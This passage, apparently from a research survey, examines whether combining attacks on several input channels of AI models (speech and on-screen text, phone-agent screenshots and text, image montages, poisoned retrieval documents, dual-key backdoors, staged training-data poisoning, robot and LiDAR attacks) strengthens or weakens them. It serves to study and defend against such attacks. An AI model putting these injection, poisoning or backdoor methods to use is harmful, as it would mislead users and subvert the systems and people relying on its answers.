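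| Gemini 3.7 Flash, visual | 0.76 | 2.60 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.60 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, audio | 6.69 | 12.21 | 18.1 | 18.9 | 17.71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, visual | 0.15 | 1.53 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, audio | 1.67 | 2.60 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 5.65 |

The two messages are clearly synergistic on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, where the joint attack beats the independence baseline by about 20 points on both question types. On visual questions, it also beats the additive baseline by 8.5 points, so the model must have followed the attacker on some questions only when both messages were present.

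The Gemini results are much harder to interpret. Chen and Ghadiyaram conclude that speech and on-screen text together are stronger than either alone for most models and question types. That conclusion uses the strongest-single baseline. The joint attack exceeds the independence baseline in only three of the six Gemini rows, by 1.2, 4.0 and 1.4 points, and falls short by 0.4 to 0.6 points in the other three.

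The reliability of these gaps depends on the number of questions. The percentages move in steps of about 0.15 points, which suggests roughly 655 questions of each type. If each condition had used different questions, the 95% margins around the three positive gaps would be about ±3.0, ±4.1 and ±2.3 points, too wide to rule out independence for any of them. Because every condition used the same questions, the margins are probably narrower, and the 4-point gap for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite-preview on audio questions may well be real. The apparent interference for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on visual questions is a difference of about two questions.

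The same calculation supports the Qwen results, which exceed the values expected under independence by more than four times their margins of error. But it also shows that the joint attack's 2.8-point lead over the additive baseline on audio questions could be chance.

A second experiment found a large joint effect but did not establish synergy. Chen and Ghadiyaram had Qwen2.5-Omni-7B choose which of ten tasks a robot should carry out, based on two camera images and a spoken instruction. The model never chose the attacker's task in 200 trials without an attack. Misleading speech led it to choose that task in 50 trials, and adding matching text to one of the images raised the number to 140. An unrelated spoken sentence had no effect, with or without matching text, so distraction is an unlikely explanation.

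However, the experiment has no condition with misleading text alone. If text alone succeeded in 60% of trials, the joint rate of 70% would match the independence baseline. If it succeeded in fewer than 45%, the joint rate would exceed even the additive baseline.

### Why a failed message can still help

Chen and Ghadiyaram also checked whether misleading speech moves a model towards the attacker's answer even when the final answer stays the same. They read out the scores that Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gives each answer at successive layers. On 113 WorldSense questions, they compared how much the speech raised the score of the attacker's answer with how much it raised the scores of the other wrong answers. In a late layer, the attacker's answer gained more on 27 of the 28 questions that the model answered correctly both with and without the attack.

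Synergy between messages that agree may therefore arise as in the bell-curve example, where speech removes part of the decision margin and on-screen text removes the rest. But the evidence is indirect, because the measurement covers only speech and leaves out the correct answer's score.

### A second channel or a second exposure

The aligned attack also exposes the model to the same message twice, and the amount of exposure affects the success rate. On WorldSense, saying the misleading sentence 50 times instead of once raised the success rate on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B from 44.04% to 61.67%. The MMA-Bench attack already repeats its sentence throughout the clip, so saying it once more would probably add little, but Chen and Ghadiyaram did not compare the aligned attack with a single-channel attack that delivers the message twice.

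*MobileInject* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) made this comparison with agents that operate an Android phone. These agents receive each screen as both a screenshot and a structured text description. The attacker plants an instruction in third-party material such as a message, an email or a web page. The study paired nine everyday tasks with twelve attacker goals to make 108 test cases, and counted an attack as successful when the phone reached the state the attacker wanted.

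For the comparison, they tested Gemini-2.5-Flash on four of the nine tasks.

| Where the agent receives the instruction | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Once in the text description | 68.8% |
| Twice in the text description | 72.9% |
| Twice in the screenshot | 27.8% |
| Once in each | 85.4% |

Repeating the instruction in the text description raised the success rate by about 4 percentage points, while showing it in the screenshot raised it by almost 17. If 27.8% is taken as the success rate of a single exposure in the screenshot, the independence baseline is 77.5% and the additive baseline is 96.6%. The aligned attack therefore shows modest synergy relative to the independence baseline but falls well below the additive one.

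The experiment is small, however, with only 48 cases (four tasks with twelve goals each). The text-only rates correspond to 33 and 35 successes and the aligned rate to 41, so the difference between two exposures in one channel and one in each is six cases, or 12.5 points. The 95% margin on that difference would be about ±16 points if the conditions had used different cases. They used the same cases, which narrows the margin, but Wang and colleagues point out that these cases share tasks and goals and so are not statistically independent. The screenshot rate does not correspond to a whole number of successes out of 48, so it may come from a different set of cases.

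Wang and colleagues also tested a reinforced attack, which claims false authority and presents the attacker's goal as a natural next step. They report that it succeeded 85.4% of the time and that the agent completed none of the user's own tasks. The table gives the same result for the aligned attack, so it is unclear whether that attack also used the reinforced wording. If it did and the single-channel attacks did not, the wording would explain part of the difference.

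The paper's case-by-case comparison is more direct evidence of synergy. In 30 of the 108 cases, the attack failed when placed in only the screenshot or only the text description, but succeeded when placed in both at once. Wang and colleagues suggest that the screenshot ties the instruction to the current screen, while the text description makes it easy to act on. However, an agent that behaves slightly differently on each run will produce some of these cases by chance, along with some of the reverse, in which the attack works in one input but fails when placed in both. The 30 cases would be more convincing if they were reported alongside the number of reverse cases.

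The aligned attack is also the easiest to carry out on a phone. An email that appears on the screen normally appears in the text description too, so whoever writes it reaches both channels without extra effort. The single-channel conditions are useful mainly to a defender, because they suggest that hiding untrusted content from the text description would reduce the attack's success considerably, even if the screenshot still showed it.

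### When added text strengthens or weakens an image attack

Two cues can support the same answer without repeating the same words. In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) searched large collections of web images for logos, symbols and fragments of text that models associate with a particular class, excluding text that spells out the class name. They then pasted the candidates onto images from other classes, kept those that most often produced the desired error, and looked for the best position. They report that text and graphics reinforce each other, with success rates of up to 100%.

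Because the search selects cues that work well separately, the independence baseline is already close to 100%, so a rate of 100% is weak evidence of reinforcement here. Both cues are also in the same image, so the study concerns two manipulations of a single input channel. It suggests that an attacker who controls only the image may not need a second channel to add a second cue.

Hu, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *VisualMontage* that text can also weaken an image attack. Their attack tries to mislead models about real events by selecting authentic pictures from a video and arranging them as social media posts that suggest a false claim about what happened. The captions must describe only what is visible and cannot state the claim.

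One part of the study varied the captions and tested the model GPT-5.6-luna on 38 cases about aerospace operations. The model answered each case five times in each condition.

| What the model sees | False claim accepted |
|---|---|
| Pictures only | 72.11% |
| Captions only | 41.58% |
| Posts with neutral captions | 61.05% |
| Posts with captions written for the attack | 63.68% |

Captions written for the attack did 2.63 percentage points better than neutral descriptions, a difference of 5 answers out of 190 that could easily be chance. The complete posts also did worse than the pictures alone, which counts as interference, and far worse than the 84% expected if pictures and captions acted independently. Hu and colleagues suggest that an accurate caption makes clear what a picture shows, leaving less room for a misleading interpretation.

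The interference is uncertain. The 8.4-point gap amounts to 16 answers, and answers to the same case are not independent. Some posts may also contain only text. The complete feed would then show fewer pictures than the picture-only version, which could explain part of the loss.

These results are compatible with the large gains from matching speech and on-screen text. The on-screen text in Chen and Ghadiyaram's study names the attacker's answer, while the captions in *VisualMontage* must be true and cannot mention it. Two inputs most plausibly reinforce each other when both support the false answer, whereas an accurate caption may act as a partly clean input.

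An attacker may still want the captions, because they make the posts look more ordinary. Claude Haiku 5.5 rated 84.21% of the aerospace feeds natural with captions and 52.63% without them. Comparing only success rates therefore leaves out one reason for using a second input.

### Two messages that disagree

Chen and Ghadiyaram also tested speech that named one wrong object together with on-screen text that named another. The table shows the percentage of times the models chose each object, with the success rate of the same kind of message alone in brackets. "Either target" is the sum of the first two columns.

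| Model and question type | Speech's target | Text's target | Either target | Both messages aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, visual | 20.51 (24.27) | 57.59 (50.34) | 78.10 | 83.13 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, audio | 21.15 (34.93) | 27.05 (46.17) | 48.20 | 83.43 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite-preview, audio | 6.87 (6.23) | 11.09 (10.23) | 17.96 | 19.85 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, audio | 7.02 (6.69) | 7.33 (12.21) | 14.35 | 17.71 |
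| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, audio | 5.50 (1.67) | 3.66 (2.60) | 9.16 | 5.65 |

On audio questions, the two messages interfere strongly with each other in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Each reaches its own target much less often than it would alone, and their combined rate is 48.20%, compared with 83.43% for the aligned attack.

Whether the inputs agree matters much less on visual questions. Under the conflicting attack, the model chose one of the two wrong objects 78.10% of the time, only 5 percentage points less often than it chose the single target of the aligned attack. On-screen text succeeded more often with conflicting speech (57.59%) than without it (50.34%). One possible explanation is that the speech drew the model away from the correct answer, and the text benefited because it was the stronger of the two messages.

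Conflicting messages look even more harmful if the attacker wants any wrong answer instead of a particular one. They lowered Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy on visual questions by 56.12 points, compared with 60.25 for the aligned messages. Speech alone lowered it by 12.85 points and text alone by 35.21, which gives an additive baseline of 48.06. The conflicting messages exceeded that baseline, and they did so on audio questions too, where they lowered accuracy by 29.89 points against a baseline of 25.34.

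On audio questions, the conflicting attack lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's accuracy by 8.40 points, compared with 5.19 for the aligned attack. Chen and Ghadiyaram summarise non-aligned attacks as weaker. That holds for most of the targeted success rates, but a system's operator would also have to worry about wrong answers the attacker didn't target.

### Rivals with different targets

A single attacker who wants a particular answer has no reason to send conflicting messages, but uncoordinated attackers with different goals may do so. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines this situation in systems that search a collection of documents and give the results to a language model to base its answer on. An attacker "poisons" such a system by adding documents that support a false answer.

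Chen and colleagues built a benchmark called PoisonArena and tested seven published attack methods on it, first alone and then in simulated contests. In each contest, two or more methods targeted the same question, each promoting a different wrong answer. They rotated the wrong answers among the methods so that none benefited from a more believable one.

The table shows attack success rates in percent and F1, a retrieval score that is 100 if the system retrieves all of an attacker's documents and nothing else.

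| Method | Success alone | Success in contests | Retrieval alone | Retrieval in contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 87.2 | 57.7 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| PoisonedRAG (white-box) | 84.2 | 12.3 | 97.8 | 17.7 |
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 73.8 | 7.6 | 97.4 | 10.3 |
| AdvDecoding | 49.0 | 10.6 | 98.9 | 16.0 |
| CorpusPoison | 41.4 | 6.2 | 85.2 | 27.6 |
| ContentPoison | 36.0 | 0.8 | 45.0 | 0.8 |
| GARAG | 7.0 | 0.6 | 63.2 | 1.5 |

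Some of this decline is unavoidable. If an answer can match only one attacker's target, four equally strong attackers can each succeed at most 25% of the time. But competition also changed the ranking. The black-box version of PoisonedRAG did much better than AdvDecoding when each was used alone, but consistently lost to it when the two competed. ContentPoison's success rate fell from 36% to below 10% with one rival and approached zero as more joined.

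The retrieval scores suggest that much of the interference happens before the language model reads anything. The system passes only a limited number of documents to the model, so one attacker's documents can push out another's. GASLITE keeps its place in the search results and remains the most successful method. When Chen and colleagues bypassed the search and gave the model one document from each method, GASLITE still did best, so the content of its documents helps too.

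Attacks interfere in this way only when they compete for the same limited space. Speech and on-screen text normally do not, because a video assistant receives both. The rival documents also all arrive through one channel, the document collection, so PoisonArena is better evidence about competition within a channel than about attacks on two channels.

The order of the attacks can also matter. ContentPoison succeeded on about 10% of questions when it and CorpusPoison attacked at the same time, and on none when it went first. When it went second and could see CorpusPoison's documents, it succeeded on 40%, slightly more than it achieved alone. Chen and colleagues note that seeing the other attacker's documents usually helps but did not change which methods were strongest overall, and GASLITE won regardless of the order.

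A system can be unsafe even when each of several competing attackers has a low success rate, because a false answer misleads the user whichever attacker wins. Researchers measuring the harm from competing attacks should therefore also report the overall rate of wrong answers.

Conflict may still help a defender, because contradictory inputs suggest that something is wrong. Of the three defences Chen and colleagues tested, TrustRAG was the most effective, probably because it deals directly with contradictions among the retrieved documents. It reduced the solo success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG from 73.8% to 5.2%, although GASLITE still reached 80.4%. A single attacker who controls several inputs can avoid such contradictions.

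### Parts that are harmless separately

In the third case, neither input conveys the harmful message on its own. A photograph of a medicine bottle is harmless, and so is the question "How many of these should I take?" Together they may call for caution, depending on what is in the bottle and who is asking. A filter that checks the picture and the text separately would flag neither.

Dual-key backdoors are the purest form of synergistic vulnerability. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model, usually by adding manipulated examples to its training data. A dual-key backdoor takes effect only when one trigger appears in the image and another in the text. In the ideal case, the error rate is 0% on clean inputs, 0% with either trigger alone and 100% with both, so testing one trigger at a time won't reveal the backdoor. All the baselines then predict 0% error for the two triggers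 together, which makes the synergy as large as possible. This synergy comes from the planted rule, so it isn't evidence of how the model combines ordinary inputs.

*VisualMontage* applies the same principle without tampering with the model. For example, an attacker might publish two accurate posts, one with an authentic photograph of residents waiting for help and the other with an authentic photograph of a rescue boat leaving. If the attacker omits the evacuation that took place in between, the posts together falsely suggest that the boat abandoned the residents.

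Hu and colleagues define this by limiting the effect of any single post. Let P(h | S) be a model's reported support for the false claim h after seeing the posts S. The singleton load is the largest increase in support that one post alone causes, compared with asking about the claim without any posts. The attacker tries to make P(h | S) as large as possible for the whole feed while keeping the singleton load below a fixed value.

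To choose and order the pictures, the attack estimates how much a pair f₁, f₂ achieves together:

ω = P(h | f₁, f₂) − max{P(h | f₁), P(h | f₂)}

This is the gain over the strongest-single baseline, so a positive value shows only that the second picture helps. The gain can also change sign when the pictures are swapped, because a model may treat their order as a sequence of causes and effects.

The benchmark contains 544 false claims about 61 videos. The table shows how often the models accepted them, averaged over six proprietary models, such as GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and six with publicly available weights.

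| What the model sees | Proprietary | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 0.45% | 1.89% |
| Frames from the whole video, in order | 7.61% | 9.01% |
| Frames from the whole video, shuffled | 7.92% | 8.46% |
| The attacker's posts | 61.93% | 68.71% |
| The attacker's posts, counting only successes that pass an audit | 56.89% | 63.28% |

Claude Haiku 5.5 audited the feeds to check that the posts were accurate and that none had much influence alone. Because 92.65% of the feeds passed, most of the successes cannot come from a single misleading post.

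Whether this is synergy by the independence baseline depends on how strict the limit on each post's individual effect is. The feeds contain 5 to 12 items. If each of eight posts had a 10% chance of convincing the model alone, independence would predict that the whole feed succeeds 57% of the time. Small individual effects can therefore produce a large joint effect without synergy, and a claim that the posts work only in combination would need measured individual success rates well below 10%.

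The comparison with frames from the whole video is also limited because, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, it changes both which frames the model sees and how they are arranged. Shuffling frames from the whole video had little effect, but shuffling the frames the attacker selected would be a more useful test. If the attack's success rate stayed high, leaving out the exculpatory moments would be enough, and the order would contribute little.

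Adding more parts does not reliably strengthen the attack. In a test of different lengths, the attack succeeded with 64.85% of 6-post feeds, 72.50% of 15-post feeds and 62.00% of 30-post feeds. Long feeds were also much harder to construct within the rules. Counting failed attempts and feeds that did not pass the audit, the success rates fell to 33.90%, 9.86% and 5.56%, respectively.

### Checking the parts and checking the whole

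A filter that examines the parts of an attack one at a time should hardly be able to detect it if every part is accurate. Hu and colleagues tested this on 42 feeds about sports training, again with Claude Haiku 5.5. They measured how well the model ranked malicious feeds above benign ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.509 both on single pictures and on pictures with their captions, and 0.630 on the whole sequence.

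Examining the whole feed therefore helps, but not enough. At the chosen threshold, the filter caught 21.43% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 9.52% of the benign feeds. Blocking everything it flagged left an attack success rate of 76.19%, compared with 80.95% for the filters that examined the parts. Hu and colleagues caution that even this small gain may come from the posts' timestamps instead of their content. A misleading feed can share many pictures with an honest one, so telling them apart often depends on knowing what the attacker left out.

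A second model that reviews the first one's conclusion has a similar problem. Across the combinations Hu and colleagues tested, 35.3% to 76.7% of the attacks still succeeded after such a review. In a smaller study of emergency responses, a reviewer that saw only the feed accepted 42.11% of the false claims the first model had rejected.

When the reviewer received the first model's confidence and explanation as well as its verdict, slightly fewer attacks succeeded, but the share of false claims that it accepted with high confidence rose from 30.56% to 68.06%. The explanation looks like a second source that agrees with the feed, although the first model derived it from the same posts. Agreement between inputs is good evidence only if they reach the system independently, and an attacker who supplies one may in effect have supplied both.

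## When one damaged input decides the result

Damaging a second input sometimes adds little to the harm from damaging the first. *Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in the most detail, by corrupting the text, pictures and sound given to AI models, separately and together. It did not use optimised attacks.

### Corrupting text, picture and sound

Kang and colleagues' benchmark, SCEVAL, consists of 273 multiple-choice questions about videos and images with sound, taken from three existing datasets. Annotators checked that each question had a single defensible answer. The researchers tested 14 models with 14 kinds of corruption: four for text, seven for pictures and three for sound. Each kind has four levels of severity: 10, 30, 50 and 70. At severity 70, for example, they dropped 70% of the words or silenced 70% of the soundtrack. They left the answer options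 intact and warned the models in the prompt that inputs might be degraded.

Only a few kinds of corruption did much harm alone. At severity 70, visual noise, dropped words and shuffled words each lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points on average, and cutting or muting part of the sound lowered it by about 7. Low resolution, defocus blur and distorted sound had little effect.

Kang and colleagues then tested 29 combinations of the more harmful corruptions on four of the models. Six combinations damage text and picture, six damage text and sound, six damage picture and sound, and eleven damage all three.

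They compared each joint condition with two scores. Comparison with the model's score on clean inputs measures the total harm from the combination. Comparison with its lowest score under any single corruption tests whether the combination is worse than the worst single corruption. For Gemini 3 Flash, the lowest single-corruption score was 67.40%, when 70% of the words were missing, and the lowest of the 29 joint scores was higher, at 70.14%. Across all four models, only 3 of the 116 joint scores were below the model's lowest single-corruption score, all of them for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus and by at most 1.09 points.

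This second comparison is hard for a joint condition to pass because the severities needn't match. For example, a condition that drops 30% of the words and adds some visual noise has to do more harm than one that drops 70% of the words.

### Less damage than the sum

Kang and colleagues also used the additive baseline, which does match severities. The table shows by how many percentage points the joint damage fell short of the sum of the separate damages. Each figure averages four joint conditions, or eight where all three channels are damaged. An asterisk marks results that are not significant at the 5% level.

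| Model | Text and picture | Text and sound | Picture and sound | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 0.94* | 5.79* | 5.46 | 2.58* |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.50 | 12.78 | 12.36 | 22.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.51* | 6.77 | 8.72 | 10.73 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 5.46* | 6.00 | 8.65 | 11.63 |

All 16 averages suggest redundancy, but some of the individual results behind them could still show the opposite. The next table breaks down the text-and-picture column for two of the models, giving accuracies in percent with dropped words and visual noise at severity 30 (mild) or 70 (heavy). "Worse alone" is the lower of the two accuracies when only one input is corrupted at the same severity. The additive baseline is calculated from the paper's single-corruption scores.

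| Words dropped, visual noise | Gemini 3 Flash: worse alone | Additive | Measured | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus: worse alone | Additive | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, mild | 71.98 | 65.56 | 71.55 | 72.21 | 70.90 | 67.96 |
| Mild, heavy | 67.79 | 58.82 | 70.14 | 70.37 | 68.95 | 63.01 |
| Heavy, mild | 67.40 | 60.98 | 72.50 | 64.10 | 62.79 | 70.37 |
| Heavy, heavy | 67.40 | 54.24 | 71.43 | 64.10 | 60.84 | 65.88 |

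Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus shows both synergy and redundancy. Removing 30% of the words lowers its score by 1.4 points and heavy noise lowers it by 3.3, but together they lower it by 10.6. When 70% of the words are missing, the joint loss is smaller than the sum of the separate losses, and even smaller than the loss from the missing words alone. So the average of 0.94 doesn't mean that the effects of the two corruptions are additive in this model. The independence baseline leads to the same conclusions, because it differs from the additive one by at most 2.2 points in this table.

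Gemini 3 Flash shows redundancy in all four rows. Three of them also show interference, because the model scored higher with both inputs damaged than with only one.

Accuracy may miss some of the harm, because corrupting a further input could make errors harder to notice even if it barely changes their number. The four models also had to state their confidence. With clean inputs, they gave an average of 17% of their wrong answers with high confidence. This share rose to 27% when mildly damaged text was combined with heavy visual noise, and to 32% under the worst combination of all three channels.

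### When heavier text damage does less harm

With picture and sound intact, a model does worse when more words are missing. But under heavy visual noise, all 14 models were more accurate with 70% of the words missing than with 30% missing, by between 0.48 and 3.61 points.

The average difference is 2 points, or five to six of the 273 questions. All the models answered the same questions and several are versions of each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 14 independent experiments would be. But the reversal also appeared when models wrote a short answer instead of choosing an option, so the answer format is unlikely to be the cause.

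Kang and colleagues suggest that models rely more on the picture when the text is visibly damaged. With 30% of a question's words missing, a model might still treat the text as reliable and answer a misleading version of the question. With 70% missing, it might stop relying on the text and use the noisy picture more. This remains a suggestion because they measured accuracy, not how much weight the models gave each input, and they state that the contrast doesn't identify a mechanism.

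Their detailed results raise a further doubt, because dropping more words also raised accuracy under mild visual noise, by 0.33 to 2.63 points in all four models with full joint tests. If heavy noise makes the models rely on mildly damaged text, the reversal should weaken when the noise is mild. For Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, mild noise alone lowers accuracy by only 1.3 points. It is hard to see why so little noise would reverse the effect of losing most of the question, so the single and joint test runs may have differed in some other way.

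### How far to trust the figures

Because nobody optimised the corruptions, SCEVAL can't show that joint attacks are redundant. An attacker would look for a pair of changes that work well together, but SCEVAL dropped words and added noise at random.

Removing unusable material also distorts the results. Annotators judged 19,944 corrupted pictures and soundtracks and rejected about a fifth of them as uninterpretable. This is sensible for testing models on inputs a person could still understand, but the remaining questions are probably easier. At severity 50, annotators rejected 35% of the muted soundtracks and 2% of the noisy pictures.

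Gemini 3 Flash's scores show this effect. When text and picture were damaged, muting part of the sound as well raised the model's accuracy in all eight comparisons, by 0.3 to 10.3 points. Sixteen of the 116 joint scores are higher than the model's clean score, although Kang and colleagues write that all joint conditions remain worse than clean inputs. All 16 involve damaged sound. The largest shortfall, 22.62 points, comes from such conditions and is probably exaggerated.

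The text-and-picture results are the most reliable in this respect, since the annotators rejected very few noisy pictures and didn't filter the text. However, these results include the one that is hardest to believe, and filtering can't explain it. At severity 70, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell by 8.6 points with shuffled words and 10.6 points with visual noise, but by only 0.3 points with both.

Some other figures in the paper also conflict. One table lists 95 questions that at least one of the 14 models got wrong on clean inputs, but the weakest model's accuracy implies that it alone missed about 98. The confidence intervals for the four headline comparisons are all exactly plus or minus one point, which is too narrow for 273 questions. The direction of the results is therefore better supported than their size.

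In a separate comparison with people, Kang and colleagues used only questions whose original answer remained defensible after the damage, and the results are more plausible. The models lost 10.7 points under the worst text corruption, 11.0 under the worst visual corruption and 12.0 under the worst combination of the two. The combined loss was slightly larger than either single loss but far below their sum of 21.7. People lost only 1.8, 2.2 and 3.2 points, so the questions hadn't simply become impossible. This comparison is also approximate, because each condition has its own subset of questions.

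### When one channel carries the answer

A joint attack may also do little more than a single one because the model hardly uses the second channel, as in Tian and Xu's PCL model. The joint damage then roughly equals the sum of the separate damages, since attacking the second channel alone also does little. Such a modality preference alone therefore can't explain the results for Gemini 3 Flash, where heavy text damage and heavy visual noise each lowered the score by more than 13 points.

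*Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems* (2025) describes a system where such a preference seems likely. Its models classify a patient as normal or abnormal from two chest X-rays and the text of the accompanying report. The study compares early fusion, late fusion with a trained final layer, and an "ensemble" that adds the scores from the two channels.

The researchers attacked the X-rays with FGSM and PGD, the gradient attacks described earlier. They attacked the text by deleting half the words or replacing 20% or 40% of them with synonyms. They tested the image and text attacks separately and together. Strong image attacks considerably reduced the accuracy of the early-fusion and ensemble models. The researchers concluded that models with both inputs withstand attacks better than models with one.

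The choice of text weakens that conclusion. The text includes the radiologist's findings and overall impression, so it may state that the patient has no acute disease. A model that reads this statement can make its prediction with little use of the X-rays. Late fusion can learn to favour the text because its final layer is trained on the predictions from both channels, while the ensemble has no such layer. Resistance to image attacks may therefore come from relying on the report rather than from combining the two sources well.

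If so, attacking both channels should do about as much harm as attacking the text alone. Repeating the combined attacks on models whose text input gives only the reason for the examination, not the radiologist's conclusions, would show whether the X-rays protect the model when the text doesn't contain the answer.

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) report another kind of dominance in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They poisoned two stages of language model training by adding trigger phrases to the data, aiming to make the finished model comply with harmful requests. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers. In the second, it learns which of two answers people prefer, either directly (DPO) or through a separate reward model that scores its answers (PPO).

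In one experiment, separate attackers poisoned the fine-tuning and DPO stages, each using a different trigger. A reward model trained on clean data scored the responses, giving lower scores to more harmful ones. For a Llama model trained with DPO, the average score was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the fine-tuning trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. When a prompt contained both triggers, the scores closely matched those for the DPO trigger alone. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that the later-stage poison dominates.

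We can't conclude much about interaction from these numbers, though. The fine-tuning trigger lowers the score by only 0.70, so adding the two effects predicts an average of −5.93, not far from −5.23. The DPO trigger may dominate because it is much stronger rather than because it comes later. Testing this would require two triggers of similar strength. Both triggers are also phrases in the same text prompt, so the experiment has only one input channel, even though the attackers poisoned two datasets.

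The result changes when both stages use the same trigger. With PPO, poisoning either stage alone had almost no effect on the finished model, but poisoning both succeeded on the larger models, which is synergy under every baseline. With DPO, the smallest model complied with 92.8% of harmful requests when the attacker poisoned 1.5% of the preference data, and with 100% when the attacker poisoned 0.5% of the fine-tuning refusals and 1% of the preference data. Sanderson and colleagues treat these as equal budgets, but the percentages refer to different datasets, so they may not represent the same number of examples.

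Their experiments therefore don't support a general rule that one poisoned stage decides the outcome. As with misleading speech and on-screen text, the outcome depends largely on whether the two manipulations push the system towards the same result.

### When nothing is left to break

Attacks on robots can be so strong that no interaction is measurable. In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm using a camera image and a written instruction. Their attack suite, VLA-Fool, includes changes to the instruction, changes to the image, and "cross-modal misalignment" attacks, which alter both and disrupt the correspondence between parts of the image and words in the instruction. They ran all the tests in simulation.

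| Attack | Average share of tasks failed |
|---|---|
| Random code added to the instruction | 82.26% |
| Patch resembling an object in the scene | 75.4% |
| Patch on the robot arm | 100% |
| Cross-modal attack, four groups of tasks | 95.56% to 100% |

The cross-modal attack is extremely effective, but so is the patch on the robot arm, which works without changing the instruction. Nothing added to that patch could raise the failure rate. The cross-modal attack's slightly lower failure rates aren't evidence of interference either, because it doesn't include the patch and has a different objective.

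Yan and colleagues conclude that breaking the link between image and instruction is "sufficient and necessary" to make the robot fail. High failure rates support the claim that it is sufficient. To show that it is necessary, they would have to find that the robot doesn't fail while the link is intact.

The study has no condition that combines two of the single-channel attacks, and its results table gives no failure rate for clean inputs. Weaker attacks from the same suite would be a better starting point for measuring an interaction. On spatial-relation tasks, the robot failed 21.43% of the time with Gaussian noise in the image and 23.81% of the time with a misleading sentence before the instruction. If the robot never failed on clean inputs, independence would predict a joint failure rate of about 40%, and the measured rate could be well above or below that.

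### Telling the explanations apart

When a joint attack does little more harm than the stronger single attack, the model may rely on one channel, the errors may be near their maximum, or both attacks may cause errors on the same fragile examples. The model may also give less weight to a channel once the damage to it becomes obvious. The table gives a constructed example of each case, assuming no errors on clean inputs.

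| Explanation | A alone | B alone | Both | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model relies on A's channel | 40% | 2% | 41% | 41% |
| Errors are near the maximum | 97% | 90% | 99% | 99.7% |
| The same examples are fragile | 40% | 35% | 42% | 61% |
| The model discounts B's channel when both are damaged | 40% | 35% | 42% | 61% |

The four error rates are enough to show that a model relies on one channel if attack B is known to be strong. Otherwise, a small effect from B may only mean that the attack was weak. Researchers can test whether the model uses the second channel by replacing that channel's input with the input from an unrelated example. If the answers still hardly change, the model makes little use of the channel.

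A ceiling is also easy to recognise, and the remedy is to repeat the test with smaller budgets. A ceiling can't explain the SCEVAL results, because no joint score in the four models' full tests is below 63%, while guessing among four options would give 25%.

Shared fragility and discounting can produce the same error rates, so telling them apart requires results for individual examples. If the same examples are fragile, A should also break most of the examples that B breaks, and the combination should rescue few of them. Discounting can rescue examples because the model stops following a misleading input.

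Shared fragility can't cause interference, so the results for Gemini 3 Flash need another explanation, which could be discounting, sampling error or a difference between the test runs. SCEVAL tests the same questions under every condition, so a table of which questions the model gets wrong under each corruption would narrow this down without new experiments. Kang and colleagues report how much failures overlap between models, but not between corruptions.

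To test more directly whether a model discounts the damaged channel, researchers can make that channel support a different answer and count how often the model follows it as the damage increases. Even many rescued examples would not prove that the model discounts the channel. Kang and colleagues did something similar with undamaged inputs. When one channel contradicted the others, the models' answers followed it in 67% of cases for text, 81% for pictures and 82% for sound. Repeating this experiment with 30% and 70% of the words missing would test their explanation of the reversal.

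The model might also stop following damaged text because it can no longer interpret the words. Asking the model to reconstruct the question would help to distinguish this from discounting the text. If the model can restore the missing words but doesn't use them in its answer, it is discounting the text.

Removing a channel altogether provides another check, since a model that fully ignores a damaged picture should do about as well without it. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scored 70.37% with heavy visual noise but only 58.11% with blank frames, so it was still using the noisy picture. Kang and colleagues state that a corrupted picture does more harm than a missing one for all 14 models, but this model's scores don't support that, since its lowest score under any visual corruption was 70.29%.

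## Cameras and LiDAR that check each other

Many self-driving cars combine a camera with LiDAR so that one false reading is not enough to cause an accident. By the either/both logic described earlier, if the software reports an obstacle only when both sensors support it, attacks meant to make the car brake for a nonexistent obstacle should be strongly synergistic. Hiding a real obstacle would then require attacking only one sensor.

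### What has to match

A single camera records the colour, texture and direction of objects but doesn't measure their distance. LiDAR measures distance, but it produces only a sparse set of 3D points with little information about colour or texture. The software relates the two by calculating where each LiDAR point falls in the image, using the sensors' positions and angles on the car.

A fake object must therefore appear in both sensors at the same position, size and time. At 30 metres, an aiming error of one degree shifts a false image by about half a metre, roughly the width of a pedestrian. A person at 40 metres looks half as tall as the same person at 20 metres, so a false image sized for one distance doesn't fit LiDAR points at the other.

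Timing is just as demanding. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) reports that cameras on such cars typically take 10 to 30 images per second and LiDAR completes 10 to 20 scans, which the software aligns to within tens of milliseconds. A car at 54 km/h travels 75 centimetres in 50 milliseconds, enough to separate two false readings meant for the same spot.

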